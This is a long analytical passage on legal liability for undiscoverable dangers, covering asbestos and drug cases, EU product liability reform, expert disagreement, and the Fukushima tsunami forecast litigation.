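After *Borel*, a maker could still argue that nobody could have discovered the danger when it sold the product. Americans call this the *state-of-the-art defence* and Europeans the *development risk defence*. Asbestos makers raised it before the New Jersey Supreme Court in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982). They said that until the 1960s American doctors had thought the danger was limited to textile mill workers, who breathed far more dust than insulators did. A Texas judge had already concluded that the industry could have known of the danger by the mid-1930s. The New Jersey court assumed, without deciding, that the makers' account was true, and held that it was no defence.

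The judges followed a method proposed by the legal scholar John Wade. A court supposes that the maker knew of the danger, then asks whether selling the product would have been negligent. The judges called this supposition a legal fiction, since it does not imply that the maker knew or could have known. Under this method, the court judges the product by what people know at the time of the trial. Negligence law forbids this, but the judges said they were asking whether the product was safe, not whether its makers had behaved reasonably.

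The New Jersey Supreme Court also quoted another scholar, Page Keeton, who argued that if a maker must pay for a danger that only a genius could have discovered, it should also pay for an equally great danger that nobody could have discovered. The maker was equally helpless in both cases. But the same comparison could also support making it pay in neither, so the decision needed other reasons.

One reason was that makers can insure themselves and include the cost in their prices, which spreads the loss among everyone who profits from the product. The makers objected that nobody can put a price on an unknown danger. The judges replied that insurers could raise premiums generally, and that this was better than leaving the whole loss with the victims. This is a good argument about future products, but a maker could not raise the price of insulation it had already sold in 1936.

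The judges also thought that juries would struggle to decide what scientists could have discovered decades earlier. Experts in the history of science would have to speculate about research that nobody did, and might have to work out what would have been discoverable if the industry had spent the right amount on safety in previous years. Abolishing the defence avoids these questions, but it also prevents a maker who could not have known about the risk from showing that.

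Two years later, the judges had to decide how *Beshada* applied to a medicine. Carol Ann Feldman's father, a doctor, gave her the antibiotic Declomycin several times between 1960 and 1963, when she was a small child, and it turned her teeth grey. By 1960 researchers had reported similar effects from related drugs. In one study, 40 of 50 children with cystic fibrosis had dark staining after taking massive doses. The maker's expert replied that these doses were unusual, and that permanent teeth developing in 1959, when Declomycin went on sale, would not appear for another two and a half years.

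In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the New Jersey Supreme Court held makers responsible for information that was reasonably available or obtainable when they sold the product. It observed that a warning that a product may have an unknowable danger "warns one of nothing". The court restricted *Beshada* to its own circumstances without overruling it. It also required the maker to prove that it could not have known of the danger, because makers are better placed than patients to show what was known in their field. Feldman got a new trial because the company had proposed a warning about tooth discoloration in November 1962 but did not add one to Declomycin until December 1963.

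| Decision | Knowledge that the maker must answer for | Can the maker plead that nobody could have known? |
|---|---|---|
| *Borel* | What an expert would have known or found by reasonable testing | Yes |
| *Beshada* | What people know at the trial | No |
| *Feldman* | What was reasonably available or obtainable at the time of sale | Yes, if the maker proves it |

In *In re Asbestos Litigation* (1986), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey held that, even after *Feldman*, asbestos makers could not argue in their defence that the danger had been unknowable. It also held that singling them out did not violate their right to equal protection. The principle in *Beshada* applied to every maker, so it is an odd justification for a rule that applies only to asbestos makers. The rule is easier to justify by the evidence in *Borel* that the danger was knowable.

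### The European defence

In 1985, the European Community introduced strict liability for defective products in Directive 85/374. Under Article 7(e), a producer escapes liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed when he put the product into circulation. The directive let member states exclude this defence. Finland and Luxembourg did so for all products, and Spain did so for food and medicines.

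The British version of the defence instead asked whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission argued that this reintroduced negligence, because a producer could point to what others in his industry normally did. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice agreed that industry practice was not the test. It held producers to the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whether or not they had it. But the Court dismissed the case, because the Commission had not shown that British judges would apply the wrong test.

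Producers are held only to knowledge that was accessible, so the standard falls short of omniscience. Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the Court, gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes a discovery in Chinese in a local journal that does not circulate outside the region. A European producer should not be liable for missing that discovery, though he would be for missing one published in English by an American university. The European test comes close to the fourth of the five standards, the best knowledge available to anyone, and is stricter than the test in negligence. In negligence, a tug owner whose whole trade lagged behind might persuade a court that he had acted reasonably, but under the directive the habits of his trade would be irrelevant.

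In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the English High Court considered a known but undetectable danger. The claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors had known since the 1970s that some donated blood transmitted an unidentified form of hepatitis, but for part of the period in question no test could show which bags carried it. Mr Justice Burton held that the infected blood was defective because the public was entitled to expect uninfected blood. He also rejected the defence, which he thought covered only unknown risks. Once a producer knows that some of his products have a defect, he supplies them at his own risk, even if he cannot tell which ones are affected.

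The blood authority was in much the same position as Jill, who knows that one of two drugs will kill her patient but not which. Both have a world model that includes the danger. The authority could have insured against the infections or set money aside for the victims, and doctors could have told patients about the risk. This is a good reason to treat the authority differently from a producer who has never heard of the virus. But it is no reason to think the authority was at fault for supplying the blood, since many patients would have died without transfusions.

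American judges had reached the opposite result. In *Feldman*, the New Jersey Supreme Court cited its 1975 decision that a hospital and a charitable blood bank were not strictly liable for hepatitis they could not detect, because a non-profit body was supplying something vital to public health. Making such a body pay might leave less money for collecting blood, but a public health service can spread the cost of infections across all taxpayers more easily than a patient can bear it alone.

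### What changes in December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date settled by a correction published in May 2026. Member states have until 9 December to change their own laws to comply. The old directive still applies to earlier products, so courts will use both for years.

The new directive keeps the development risk defence but changes the time at which knowledge counts. The maker must prove that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either when the product was placed on the market or while it was within the maker's control. A maker keeps control for as long as it can supply software updates. Suppose a company sells an internet-connected boiler in 2027, and in 2029 engineers discover that its software can cause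 a fire. If one of the boilers catches fire in 2030, while the company can still update the software, the company will find it hard to rely on the fact that nobody knew of the danger in 2027.

An "or" joins the two times, so a maker might argue that it need only prove that the defect was undiscoverable at the time of sale. Courts will probably reject that reading, because it would make the reference to continuing control almost pointless.

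The European Union now counts software as a product, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) reports that the law's preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after it sold the product. It now loses that defence if the defect comes from software under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A manufacturer may therefore be liable for an update that makes a product dangerous, but it can still use the development risk defence and argue that nobody could have discovered the danger.

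States can still exclude the defence, though with more restrictions. A state that already excludes it may continue to do so if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. New exclusions must apply only to specific categories of products, so a country that has always allowed the defence can no longer abolish it for every product. They must also serve a public interest and be proportionate, and the state must send its proposal to the Commission and normally wait up to six months for an opinion.

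People who fall ill slowly now have longer to sue. The basic time limit is ten years from when the product reached the market, but it is 25 years if the injury appeared too late for the victim to sue within ten. Under the ten-year limit, most people with asbestosis would have lost their claims before they knew they were ill, and even 25 years would be too short for some of them.

### Which rules make it worthwhile to look?

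A maker's ignorance partly depends on how much research it does. The New Jersey Supreme Court stressed this in *Beshada*, and expected makers to do more research if they had to pay for dangers they had failed to discover. The economist Steven Shavell analysed such incentives in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle's summary of his results in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (2014), strict liability leads people to acquire the socially optimal amount of information and then take the optimal amount of care. Under negligence, the result depends on what the court examines.

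To see why, suppose the ship's owner thinks the probability of rot is 0.03. As before, an inspection costs 10, repairs cost 200, and sailing a rotten ship has an expected loss of 4,000 (all in thousands of pounds). He cares only about what he will have to pay, and he has enough money to pay it.

| Rule | Expected cost to the owner of sailing without looking | Expected cost of inspecting and repairing any rot | What he does |
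|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 120 | 16 | Inspects |
| Negligence, judging repairs only by what he knew | 0 | 16 | Sails without looking |
| Negligence, counting a failure to inspect as carelessness | 120 | 16 | Inspects |

Strict liability works because the owner bears the whole loss, so whatever makes sense for him also makes sense for everyone together. Under the second rule, he has no duty to repair the ship at a probability of 0.03, because repairs would cost more than the expected loss they prevent. If he found rot, he would have that duty, so an inspection can only cost him money. The third rule removes this reward for ignorance and is closest to actual negligence law.

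A negligence rule can also make people inspect too much. Bajtelsmit and Thistle report that Shavell and Louis Kaplow argued this happens because people who take due care avoid liability altogether. Suppose a ship's hull has a 0.003 probability of rot, and a hull repaired for rot still sinks on one voyage in ten. Counting everyone's losses, inspecting costs 13.6 on average and sailing without inspecting costs 12, so the inspection isn't worth making. But if a court holds the owner negligent whenever he sails with unrepaired rot, he has a reason to inspect. Sailing without inspecting then costs him 12 on average, while inspecting costs him only 10.6, because the crew bear the remaining risk after a repair.

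Insurance complicates all these results. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a person who can buy insurance may prefer not to know the risk, even when the information is free, under both strict liability and negligence. In their model, an activity may cause either small or large damages. Someone who finds out which beforehand will pay a correspondingly low or high price for insurance and precautions, while someone who stays ignorant can insure at an average price. A person who dislikes uncertainty may choose the average price, even though knowing would allow better precautions. This is one reason people may decline free evidence despite Good's theorem.

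These models have less clear implications for dangers that nobody could have discovered. Suppose a company believes a new material has a 1 in 50 chance of carrying a hidden danger that would cause £100 million of harm. Research costing £400,000 would find half of such dangers in time to prevent the harm, saving £1 million on average. If the company has no development risk defence, it will do the research. If a court allows the defence whenever nobody had discovered the danger, the company will not do the research. But if the defence covers only dangers that available tests would have missed, the company remains liable for everything its research would have found, so it still has enough reason to do it.

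The defence usually covers only risks that nobody could have discovered, not all risks that nobody knew about. Abolishing it would therefore do less to encourage research than the judges in *Beshada* suggested. It could still encourage companies to invent new tests, or to sell less of a product they do not understand, but only if they would be able to pay damages. Johns-Manville, the largest of the defendants, filed for bankruptcy in August 1982, the month after the decision.

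### Responsibility without blame

The economic argument leaves open whether it is fair to make a blameless person pay. Zellentin (2018), in *Outcome Responsibility*, points out that the usefulness of strict liability justifies it only for the future. It would be unfair to hold someone to a rule that was not in force when he acted just because the rule would have been convenient. The same objection applies to *Beshada*, in which manufacturers faced claims for exposure going back perhaps to the 1930s.

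Zellentin wants a reason for payment that does not depend on an existing rule. She develops *outcome responsibility*, an idea from Tony Honoré and the political philosopher David Miller. A person is outcome responsible for harm when her agency produced it in a way that may oblige her to put it right, even if she is not to blame. In Miller's example, a man lights a bonfire in his garden with proper precautions, but a gust carries sparks to his neighbour's shed. He took a reasonable gamble and lost, so he should pay for the shed. A driver who injures someone during an unforeseeable seizure causes the injury but is not outcome responsible for it, because the seizure suspended his ability to act.

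Honoré and Miller limit this responsibility to harms that the agent could reasonably have foreseen. In Zellentin's example, a woman waits at a traffic light in a vintage dress and looks so much like a driver's lost love that he crashes. She took no chance on the driver's attention. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein would limit responsibility further. He argues that an outcome cannot express someone's agency if it played no part in her deliberation.

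Zellentin extends it instead. She borrows Joseph Raz's idea of a domain of secure competence, the range of things a person knows she can do successfully unless something unusual interferes. People usually know when they are acting outside this domain. Someone who tries something she knows she does not understand is gambling with other people's safety, even if she cannot name the danger. Zellentin mentions geoengineering, large-scale intervention in the climate, as a case where people could not later plead ignorance because they already know how little they understand.

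This argument is persuasive for geoengineering and for a company that fills houses with an untested new mineral product, but less so for people who had no reason to think they were doing anything unusual. If knowing that one does not know everything were enough, the theory would cover every action. Zellentin avoids this by excluding freak accidents, which we understand well enough to call freakish. But people can also be wrong about how well they understand a risk. The owner whose ship had an undiscovered kind of decay would have thought his survey made the voyage as safe as any other.

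### Past greenhouse emissions

Much of the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere comes from people who did not know it would harm anyone. They cannot have broken a duty not to warm the planet if they could not have known they were warming it. Philosophers call this *excusable ignorance* and often treat 1990, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report, as the year after which governments could no longer claim it.

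The date from which ignorance no longer excuses emissions depends on the standard of knowledge applied. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that more carbon dioxide would warm the Earth, but he expected the warming to be slow and thought it might improve the climate of cold countries. His work therefore did not show that the warming would be harmful, though one might say that the danger was already discoverable from accessible knowledge, which is the test in *Commission v United Kingdom*. By 1979 a panel of the American National Academy of Sciences had estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 3°C, and scientists at Exxon, now ExxonMobil, were making similar projections. The late 1970s is therefore a reasonable date for large oil companies, and 1990 for governments without experts of their own. Many ordinary people could plead ignorance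 for longer.

Aquinas's test makes the excuse look weaker. Global emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than half after 1990, which suggests that many earlier emitters would have carried on even if they had known. But this is poor evidence about any particular person in 1890. Someone who burned coal to keep warm had few alternatives, and might have supported the search for one if he had known what the smoke would do.

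Zellentin thinks that her account could treat the rapid growth of air pollution in the Industrial Revolution as a deliberate gamble, which would make the polluters outcome responsible without making them blameworthy. That description is doubtful for the earliest emissions. People had burned fuel for thousands of years, and a mill owner of 1850 who knew that smoke damaged lungs and buildings had little reason to think he was gambling with the climate. His responsibility for the smoke does not obviously extend to a quite different kind of harm. The account fits the decades after scientists had raised the possibility of serious warming but before they were confident of it. Zellentin does not think that all the costs of climate change should fall on those who contributed to it.

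Most of the early emitters are dead, but their successors might still owe something because they benefited from the emissions. The philosopher Axel Gosseries argued in 2004 that people can become free-riders on their ancestors' emissions, even if neither they nor their ancestors were to blame. They enjoy the wealth that the emissions helped to produce, while other people bear much of the harm. Similarly, an heir might learn that his fortune came from ships that killed sailors through a kind of decay that nobody knew about at the time. He has done nothing wrong, but he would have trouble explaining why he should keep all of it while the sailors' families have nothing.

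A common objection is that the emissions did not make today's rich people better off than they would otherwise have been, because industrialisation changed who met and had children, and almost nobody alive today would have existed without it. But the heir's position does not seem to change if his parents met at a party that the ships paid for, because he still holds gains from an activity that harmed others. He can give up some of those gains now that he knows where they came from.

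This argument does not support unlimited liability. An heir should not have to pay more than he gained, and the net gains are hard to measure because people in poor countries have also benefited from industrial inventions such as vaccines. Nor does the argument justify making a poor person in a rich country pay as much as a wealthy one. But the duty it does support does not depend on what the emitters knew, so their ignorance does not remove it.

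## Which model must be used when experts disagree?

Many people who take risks have heard a warning from one expert and reassurance from another, unlike a mill owner of 1850, who had heard no warning about the climate. Telling such people to use the best available model of the risk doesn't help much if competent people hold different models.

Suppose the shipowner must decide now and cannot have the hull inspected again. Two competent surveyors put the probability of rot at 0.03 and 0.1. Repair is the cheaper act whenever the probability is above 0.05, so it matters which of them he believes. If he gives the gloomier figure a weight of *w* and the other figure the rest, his combined estimate is

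0.03(1 − *w*) + 0.1*w* = 0.03 + 0.07*w*,

which is above 0.05 when *w* is more than 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

The surveyors might agree if they shared what they know, but people with the same evidence can reasonably arrive at different probabilities. Suppose that 2 of the port's 20 ships of this age have had rot, compared with 3 of the 100 ships from the same builder. Both surveyors know both figures, but one thinks age matters more and the other thinks the builder does. Neither has made a mistake that the other could point out. Zimmerman set this possibility aside so that his formula would give a single answer, but an owner who has heard both surveyors cannot ignore it.

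### Four ways to handle the disagreement

The owner could follow the majority, average the estimates, prepare for the worst credible estimate, or act on any credible estimate he likes. The table shows what he should do under each policy as more surveyors agree with the optimist.

| Policy | 0.03 and 0.1 | 0.03 (two surveyors) and 0.1 | 0.03 (three surveyors) and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | No majority | Sail | Sail |
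| Average equally | Repair (0.065) | Repair (0.053) | Sail (0.048) |
| Prepare for the worst credible estimate | Repair | Repair | Repair |
| Permit any credible estimate | Either | Either | Either |

Following the majority stops one eccentric surveyor from deciding the matter. But it ignores how large a danger the minority sees, so two surveyors who put the probability at 0.03 would outvote a third who put it at 0.9. The votes may also not be independent, since two surveyors who learned the same rule of thumb from the same master provide something closer to one opinion than two.

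Averaging takes account of how large each estimate is, but the average can be far from what the experts' combined evidence supports. Suppose two surveyors both start at 0.03, and each independently finds a different sign of rot that raises his estimate to 0.1. The average is 0.1, but someone who knew of both signs should put the probability at about 0.29. The philosopher Martin Peterson also objects that a combined probability is likely to be more precise than the experts' disagreement warrants. He thinks a cautious decision-maker should consider every expert view, not only the most prominent. Elkin (2021) argues that one can respect this principle and still combine opinions by using imprecise probabilities. The owner would then put the probability of rot between 0.03 and 0.1, and the expected loss from sailing between 120 and 400. These ranges reflect his uncertainty, but repairs cost 200,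 which is within the range of expected losses, so he still doesn't know whether to repair.

If the owner prepares for the worst credible estimate, he will repair the ship. This protects the crew, but it ignores how plausible that estimate is, and precautions can have a worst case too. If the ship is carrying medicine, one doctor may think that a week's delay will kill nobody and another that it will kill hundreds. Preparing for the worst would then require the owner both to delay for repairs and to sail immediately.

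Letting an agent use any credible estimate is close to how English law treats doctors who choose between treatments. It seems fair to an owner who asked a competent surveyor and followed his advice. But the owner saves money if he believes the estimate of 0.03, and he can keep hiring surveyors until one gives it. If one competent surveyor in four would give that estimate, an owner who consults five has about a 76 per cent chance of finding at least one who gives it.

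This last policy is the worst for someone who endangers others, because it lets him choose the model that suits him. Averaging is a better starting point when the experts seem about equally competent and do not have separate evidence. If the shipowner gives his two surveyors equal weight, he should repair the ship. He can guard against his own bias by deciding how much to trust each surveyor before he hears their figures.

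### How credible must a warning be?

The policies that refer to credible estimates need a test of credibility, which writers on the *precautionary principle* have discussed at length. The 1992 Rio Conference adopted a version of the principle, which holds that if serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. Critics reply that a weak version of the principle is trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. They also argue that a strong version, which requires precautions against every scientifically plausible danger, is incoherent because precautions themselves create dangers.

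According to Hopster, supporters such as Daniel Steel think they can answer these criticisms, and all scholars working on the principle seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility and not a "far-fetched fantasy". Drawing that line is difficult. A common proposal is a *de minimis* rule, which lets people ignore any risk below some small probability. Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, argue that it is hard to state a plausible precautionary principle that such a rule would not invalidate.

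Such a rule can let small risks add up to a large one. Suppose a regulator lets each power station ignore a danger with a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year. If fifty stations each face such a danger for forty years, the chance of at least one disaster is about 2 per cent, which is not far-fetched. The rule also does not resolve a disagreement between experts if one's estimate is above the threshold and another's is below it.

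Carter and Peterson's other puzzle concerns *contextualism*, the view that whether someone counts as knowing something depends on the context in which people discuss it. On that view, two committees with the same evidence might disagree about whether a danger is known, and both could be right. Steglich-Petersen replies in *The epistemology of the precautionary principle* that the problem is familiar and conceptually harmless, but Carter and Peterson remain sceptical. Even if it is harmless in theory, someone still has to decide which committee to obey.

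Peterson has shown that some precise versions of the principle conflict with other criteria for making decisions. Stewart, in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, extends these results to deep uncertainty, where people lack reliable probabilities. The principle's defenders had hoped that the results would not apply there.

It may be a mistake to look for a single threshold, because how credible a warning must be depends on what people would have to do to heed it. If repairing the ship costs *C*, repair is the better choice when the owner gives the gloomier surveyor a weight above (*C* − 120)/280. At a cost of 200, this threshold is 2/7, as before. At 390 it is more than 96 per cent, and below 120 the owner should repair the ship even if he gives the gloomier surveyor no weight. He can therefore have good reason to take a cheap precaution against a danger he thinks improbable.

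Fairness is a reason for some caution here, since people who have to pay for a precaution, or do without something because of it, can reasonably ask for evidence that they too could accept. This objection is strong if the precaution would leave a city short of electricity, but weak if it means fitting better doors.

### A forecast of a tsunami

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off north-eastern Japan caused a tsunami that flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station. Reactors 1 to 4 lost all their alternating-current power and most of their direct-current power, and the plant released large amounts of radioactive material. Its operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had received a warning, and the Tokyo High Court's judgment of June 2025, published by Courts of Japan, details what the company knew and when.

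In July 2002 the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government body, published an evaluation of the Japan Trench, which runs along the Pacific coast. Its seismologists concluded that a magnitude 8 *tsunami earthquake* could happen anywhere along the trench from northern Sanriku to Boso, including the stretch off Fukushima, where nobody had recorded one. A tsunami earthquake causes a much larger tsunami than its shaking would suggest. The seismologists counted three in 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896, and assumed they struck at random at a constant average rate. The expected number in 30 years is then 30 × 3/400 = 0.225, and the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.225), or about 20 per cent. For any particular stretch about 200 kilometres long, they put the probability at about 6 per cent.

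The evidence was thin, because the experts treated the whole trench as one zone on the grounds that the plates meet in a similar way along its length, and gave little other reason. Before publication, officials at the Cabinet Office objected that the forecast was a poor basis for spending large sums, and got a warning about its limitations added to the preface. In 2003 the Headquarters graded the reliability of its forecasts from A to D, and gave this one an A for the size of the earthquake but a C, or "somewhat low", for both its location and its probability.

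Five months before the evaluation, the Japan Society of Civil Engineers had published a method that placed no source of tsunamis near the trench off Fukushima. TEPCO had been using this method and planned for a wave of 5.7 metres. In 2008, during a safety review, its engineers had consultants estimate the wave if an earthquake like the one in 1896 struck off Fukushima, in the position worst for the plant. The estimated wave reached 15.7 metres, and the main buildings of reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres high.

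The engineers explained this to Sakae Muto, a senior executive in the nuclear division, on 10 June 2008. They said that a wall alone would have to stand about 10 metres high on top of that ground to keep the sea out. In July, Muto decided to have the civil engineers' society study the forecast before the company committed to any construction. TEPCO expected the society to revise its method in about three years and planned to use the existing one in the meantime.

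The referral could have been a sensible inquiry or a way to put off an expensive answer. A paper in which the company explained it to other operators gives some support to both readings. In it, TEPCO conceded that it had no seismological data to refute the forecast, and noted that adopting the forecast would immediately require defences that it could not build quickly. This difficulty was real, but it had no bearing on where earthquakes happen. However, the experts TEPCO consulted about its plan did not object, and some of them doubted the forecast.

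### What the seismologists thought

In 2004 the civil engineers' society asked six seismologists to divide a weight of 1 between the hypothesis that tsunami earthquakes happen only where people have recorded them and the hypothesis that they can happen anywhere along the trench. Two gave the second hypothesis a weight of 1, two gave it 0.5 and two gave it 0.3.

Neither hypothesis had a majority, so the first of the four policies gives no answer. All six seismologists gave the second hypothesis some weight, and the average was 0.6. Multiplying this by the official 6 per cent gives a 3.6 per cent probability of such an earthquake off Fukushima within 30 years. The most pessimistic seismologists would put the probability at 6 per cent, and even those who gave the hypothesis a weight of 0.3 would have to accept 1.8 per cent.

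These figures are for the earthquake, and not every such earthquake would send a wave over the plant. TEPCO's consultants estimated in 2004 that a 10-metre tsunami would reach Unit 4 slightly less than once in 100,000 years. Their new estimate of slightly less than once in 10,000 years came in late March 2011, after the disaster. The 2004 estimate gave equal weight to the two hypotheses, and the later one used three hypotheses about where and how violently the fault might slip. TEPCO's managers therefore had to choose between models of the sea as well as models of the fault.

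### How the courts judged the forecast

Prosecutions and claims for compensation have required Japanese courts to decide whether this forecast was reliable enough to require action.

| Court and date | View of the forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo District Court, criminal trial, 2019 | Not reliable enough to justify halting the reactors | Three executives acquitted |
| Tokyo District Court, shareholders' suit, 2022 | Reliable enough to require tsunami defences | Four executives ordered to pay TEPCO ¥13.3 trillion |
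| Supreme Court, criminal case, March 2025 | A tsunami of that size was unforeseeable | Remaining acquittals final |
| Tokyo High Court, shareholders' suit, June 2025 | Worthy of respect, but not enough to require a shutdown | Executives owe nothing |

The criminal case concerned dozens of elderly people who died during or after the evacuation. *The TEPCO Shareholders’ Lawsuit*, by the anti-nuclear campaign group CNIC, reports that the 2019 judges considered only whether the executives should have halted the reactors, not whether they should have taken lesser measures. Newsday reported that the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and another executive, Ichiro Takekuro. The former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died in 2024. In *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, a commentary on the decision, Maeda (2025) considers it predictable from earlier Japanese cases. The courts have long considered both what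 a defendant could foresee and what he could have done to avoid the harm.

TEPCO's shareholders sued the executives on the company's behalf and in 2022 won damages that covered compensation, decontamination and decommissioning costs. The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) reports that the District Court found the evaluation had "a considerable scientific reliability" because the country's leading experts had compiled it. The judges also held that nuclear operators have a duty to prevent an accident even if the possibility is remote.

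The High Court accepted that top researchers had produced the forecast and that operators should respect it. But the judges found that it was not enough to make the executives liable, citing the C grades, the warning in the preface and the disagreement among seismologists. They also noted that neither the government's disaster council nor the prefectures of Fukushima and Ibaraki had used the forecast in their plans, and that the nuclear regulator had not objected when TEPCO put off acting on it in 2002.

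The C grades bear directly on whether the forecast was likely to be right. The disaster council's decision is much weaker evidence, because a council dividing a limited budget along a whole coast may leave out a danger that matters greatly to one nuclear plant. The shareholders made this point, and the High Court replied that the council had not endorsed the forecast, whatever its reasons. That is true, but the lack of an endorsement does not count much against the forecast.

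The judges also found that the experts had partly shaped the evaluation to serve as a warning. Nobody was sure where the 1611 earthquake had started. The chairman of the expert group said they had placed it off Sanriku as a second-best solution, partly because counting fewer earthquakes would lower the probability and weaken the warning. This is a fair reason to discount the forecast, since a company that adds its own safety margin to an already cautious estimate builds in caution twice. But leaving out the 1611 earthquake lowers the probability for the whole trench only from 20 to about 14 per cent, which would still have worried people living near the plant.

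### Must a warning justify a shutdown?

USALI's *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima* says the two civil courts disagreed mainly about how reliable the forecast was, but they disagreed at least as much about what it had to justify. The High Court reasoned that if the executives could foresee a tsunami above 10 metres clearly enough to have a duty to act, it might come at any time, so running the reactors while builders worked on the defences would have been unacceptable. On this reasoning, the forecast could create a duty to act only if it was good enough to justify a shutdown.

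The High Court set that standard high. TEPCO's two Fukushima plants supplied about 23 per cent of the electricity used in its region. Fuel for a thermal power station cost 6.9 to 11.2 yen per kilowatt-hour, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 yen for nuclear fuel. TEPCO would have had to persuade government agencies, local authorities and another power company that bought electricity from it to accept a shutdown. The judges therefore asked whether the forecast could have persuaded people worried about the effects of a shutdown, as well as people worried about an accident, and concluded that it could not.

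They were probably right about a shutdown, but the executives may still have had a duty to do something cheaper. The District Court awarded ¥13.3 trillion in damages, which is a rough measure of the possible loss, though it leaves out much of what the victims suffered. At an annual probability of 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is about ¥130 million a year, and at 1 in 10,000 it is about ¥1.3 billion. Both figures are far below the cost of replacing almost a quarter of a region's electricity, but either could justify sealing some doors and moving some equipment uphill. By making every duty depend on the case for a shutdown, the High Court in effect failed to consider these cheaper precautions separately.

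The shareholders argued that TEPCO could have waterproofed its buildings in about two years. The High Court answered that engineers at the time relied mainly on keeping the sea off the site, and would not have trusted waterproofing alone against a wave 5 metres above the ground. This is the best argument for its decision, since it would be unfair to judge executives in 2008 by defences that engineers learned to value in 2011. However, Japan Atomic Power, which runs the Tokai No. 2 plant further down the coast, began fitting flood doors, shutters and barriers in December 2008. The High Court found that these were not fully watertight, and that the company's reason for installing them was not a belief that a tsunami would rise above its site. But a company can reasonably guard against a flood it does not expect, so the forecast may still have given it a reason to act.

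The same answer applies to TEPCO's engineers. The judges discounted the plans for defences because the engineers wanted to pass a safety review and felt no urgency about the danger. But the review was meant to make operators consider dangers they might not take seriously on their own.

Japanese law makes a nuclear operator pay for damage from an accident without proof of fault, so TEPCO owed the victims compensation even though its executives owed nothing. The Supreme Court rejected claims against the state by three votes to one in June 2022, according to JAIF, a nuclear industry association. According to *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*, the Supreme Court dismissed appeals in nine more group actions in January 2026, after lower courts had ordered TEPCO to pay and cleared the government. In a 2024 case summarised by Japan's Ministry of Justice, the Tokyo High Court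 found that the evacuees had not shown that stricter regulation would have prevented the accident, so it did not need to decide whether the forecast had made the tsunami foreseeable.

The judges in the shareholders' case did not want future executives to rely on their decision. They said that after Fukushima, courts should require less specific foresight before holding the directors of nuclear companies responsible. It is odd to need a disaster before adopting this standard, since everyone knew in 2008 that a meltdown would be catastrophic and that records of earthquakes were short. But it would be unfair to make individuals pay trillions of yen for failing to meet a standard that no court had yet announced.

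A later case gives directors some protection even under a stricter standard. In March 2026 the Toyama District Court refused to stop Hokuriku Electric from restarting its reactors at Shika, on a peninsula that an earthquake had struck in 2024. Japan Today's *Court rejects shareholders' bid to halt planned restart of Shika reactors* reports the presiding judge's view that directors normally do not breach their duty if they restart reactors after experts have examined the reactors' safety. This gives directors a single model to follow, the one the reviewing experts accept, but it works only if those experts are willing to ask awkward questions. In August 2002 officials at the nuclear regulator asked TEPCO to calculate the tsunami the new forecast implied. A TEPCO employee resisted for about 40 minutes, and the regulator later accepted the company's plan to leave the matter to long-term research.

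### "Best available science" in climate law

International courts have faced a similar question about climate change, where governments could rely on whichever scientist suited them. In May 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave an advisory opinion on what states must do about greenhouse gases that harm the oceans. Such opinions do not bind states, but *Understanding Stringent Due Diligence in the ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (Cheigh, 2024) describes them as authoritative statements of the law.

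The Tribunal held that states must take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control this pollution. This is a duty of *due diligence*, so a state that makes a proper effort has not broken it if the sea still warms. IISD's *ITLOS clarifies state obligations under UNCLOS in relation to climate change* reports that states must choose their measures in light of the best available science and international rules, including the Paris Agreement's goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The Tribunal called the standard "stringent" because the harm could be serious and irreversible. Open Society Justice Initiative's *ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Harm and the Marine Environment* explains that the Tribunal also required precaution, so states cannot wait for scientific certainty before they act.

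The International Court of Justice took a similar view in its unanimous opinion of July 2025. Altiorem's *The ICJ's advisory opinion on climate change* describes due diligence as including passing suitable laws, assessing risks, acting on the best available science and taking preventive action despite uncertainty. For that science, the judges looked to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports assess the published research, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025). They had also met privately with IPCC scientists in November 2024, which Carbon Brief's *ICJ* calls unusual.

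The IPCC pools expert opinion, but it doesn't produce a single probability for every danger. In 2021, for example, it estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C, with 3°C as its best estimate. A government that plans for 1°C on the word of one physicist has not used the best available science. Planning for 2.5°C is within the IPCC's range but would be hard to call precaution, since the same scientists think 4°C about as credible.

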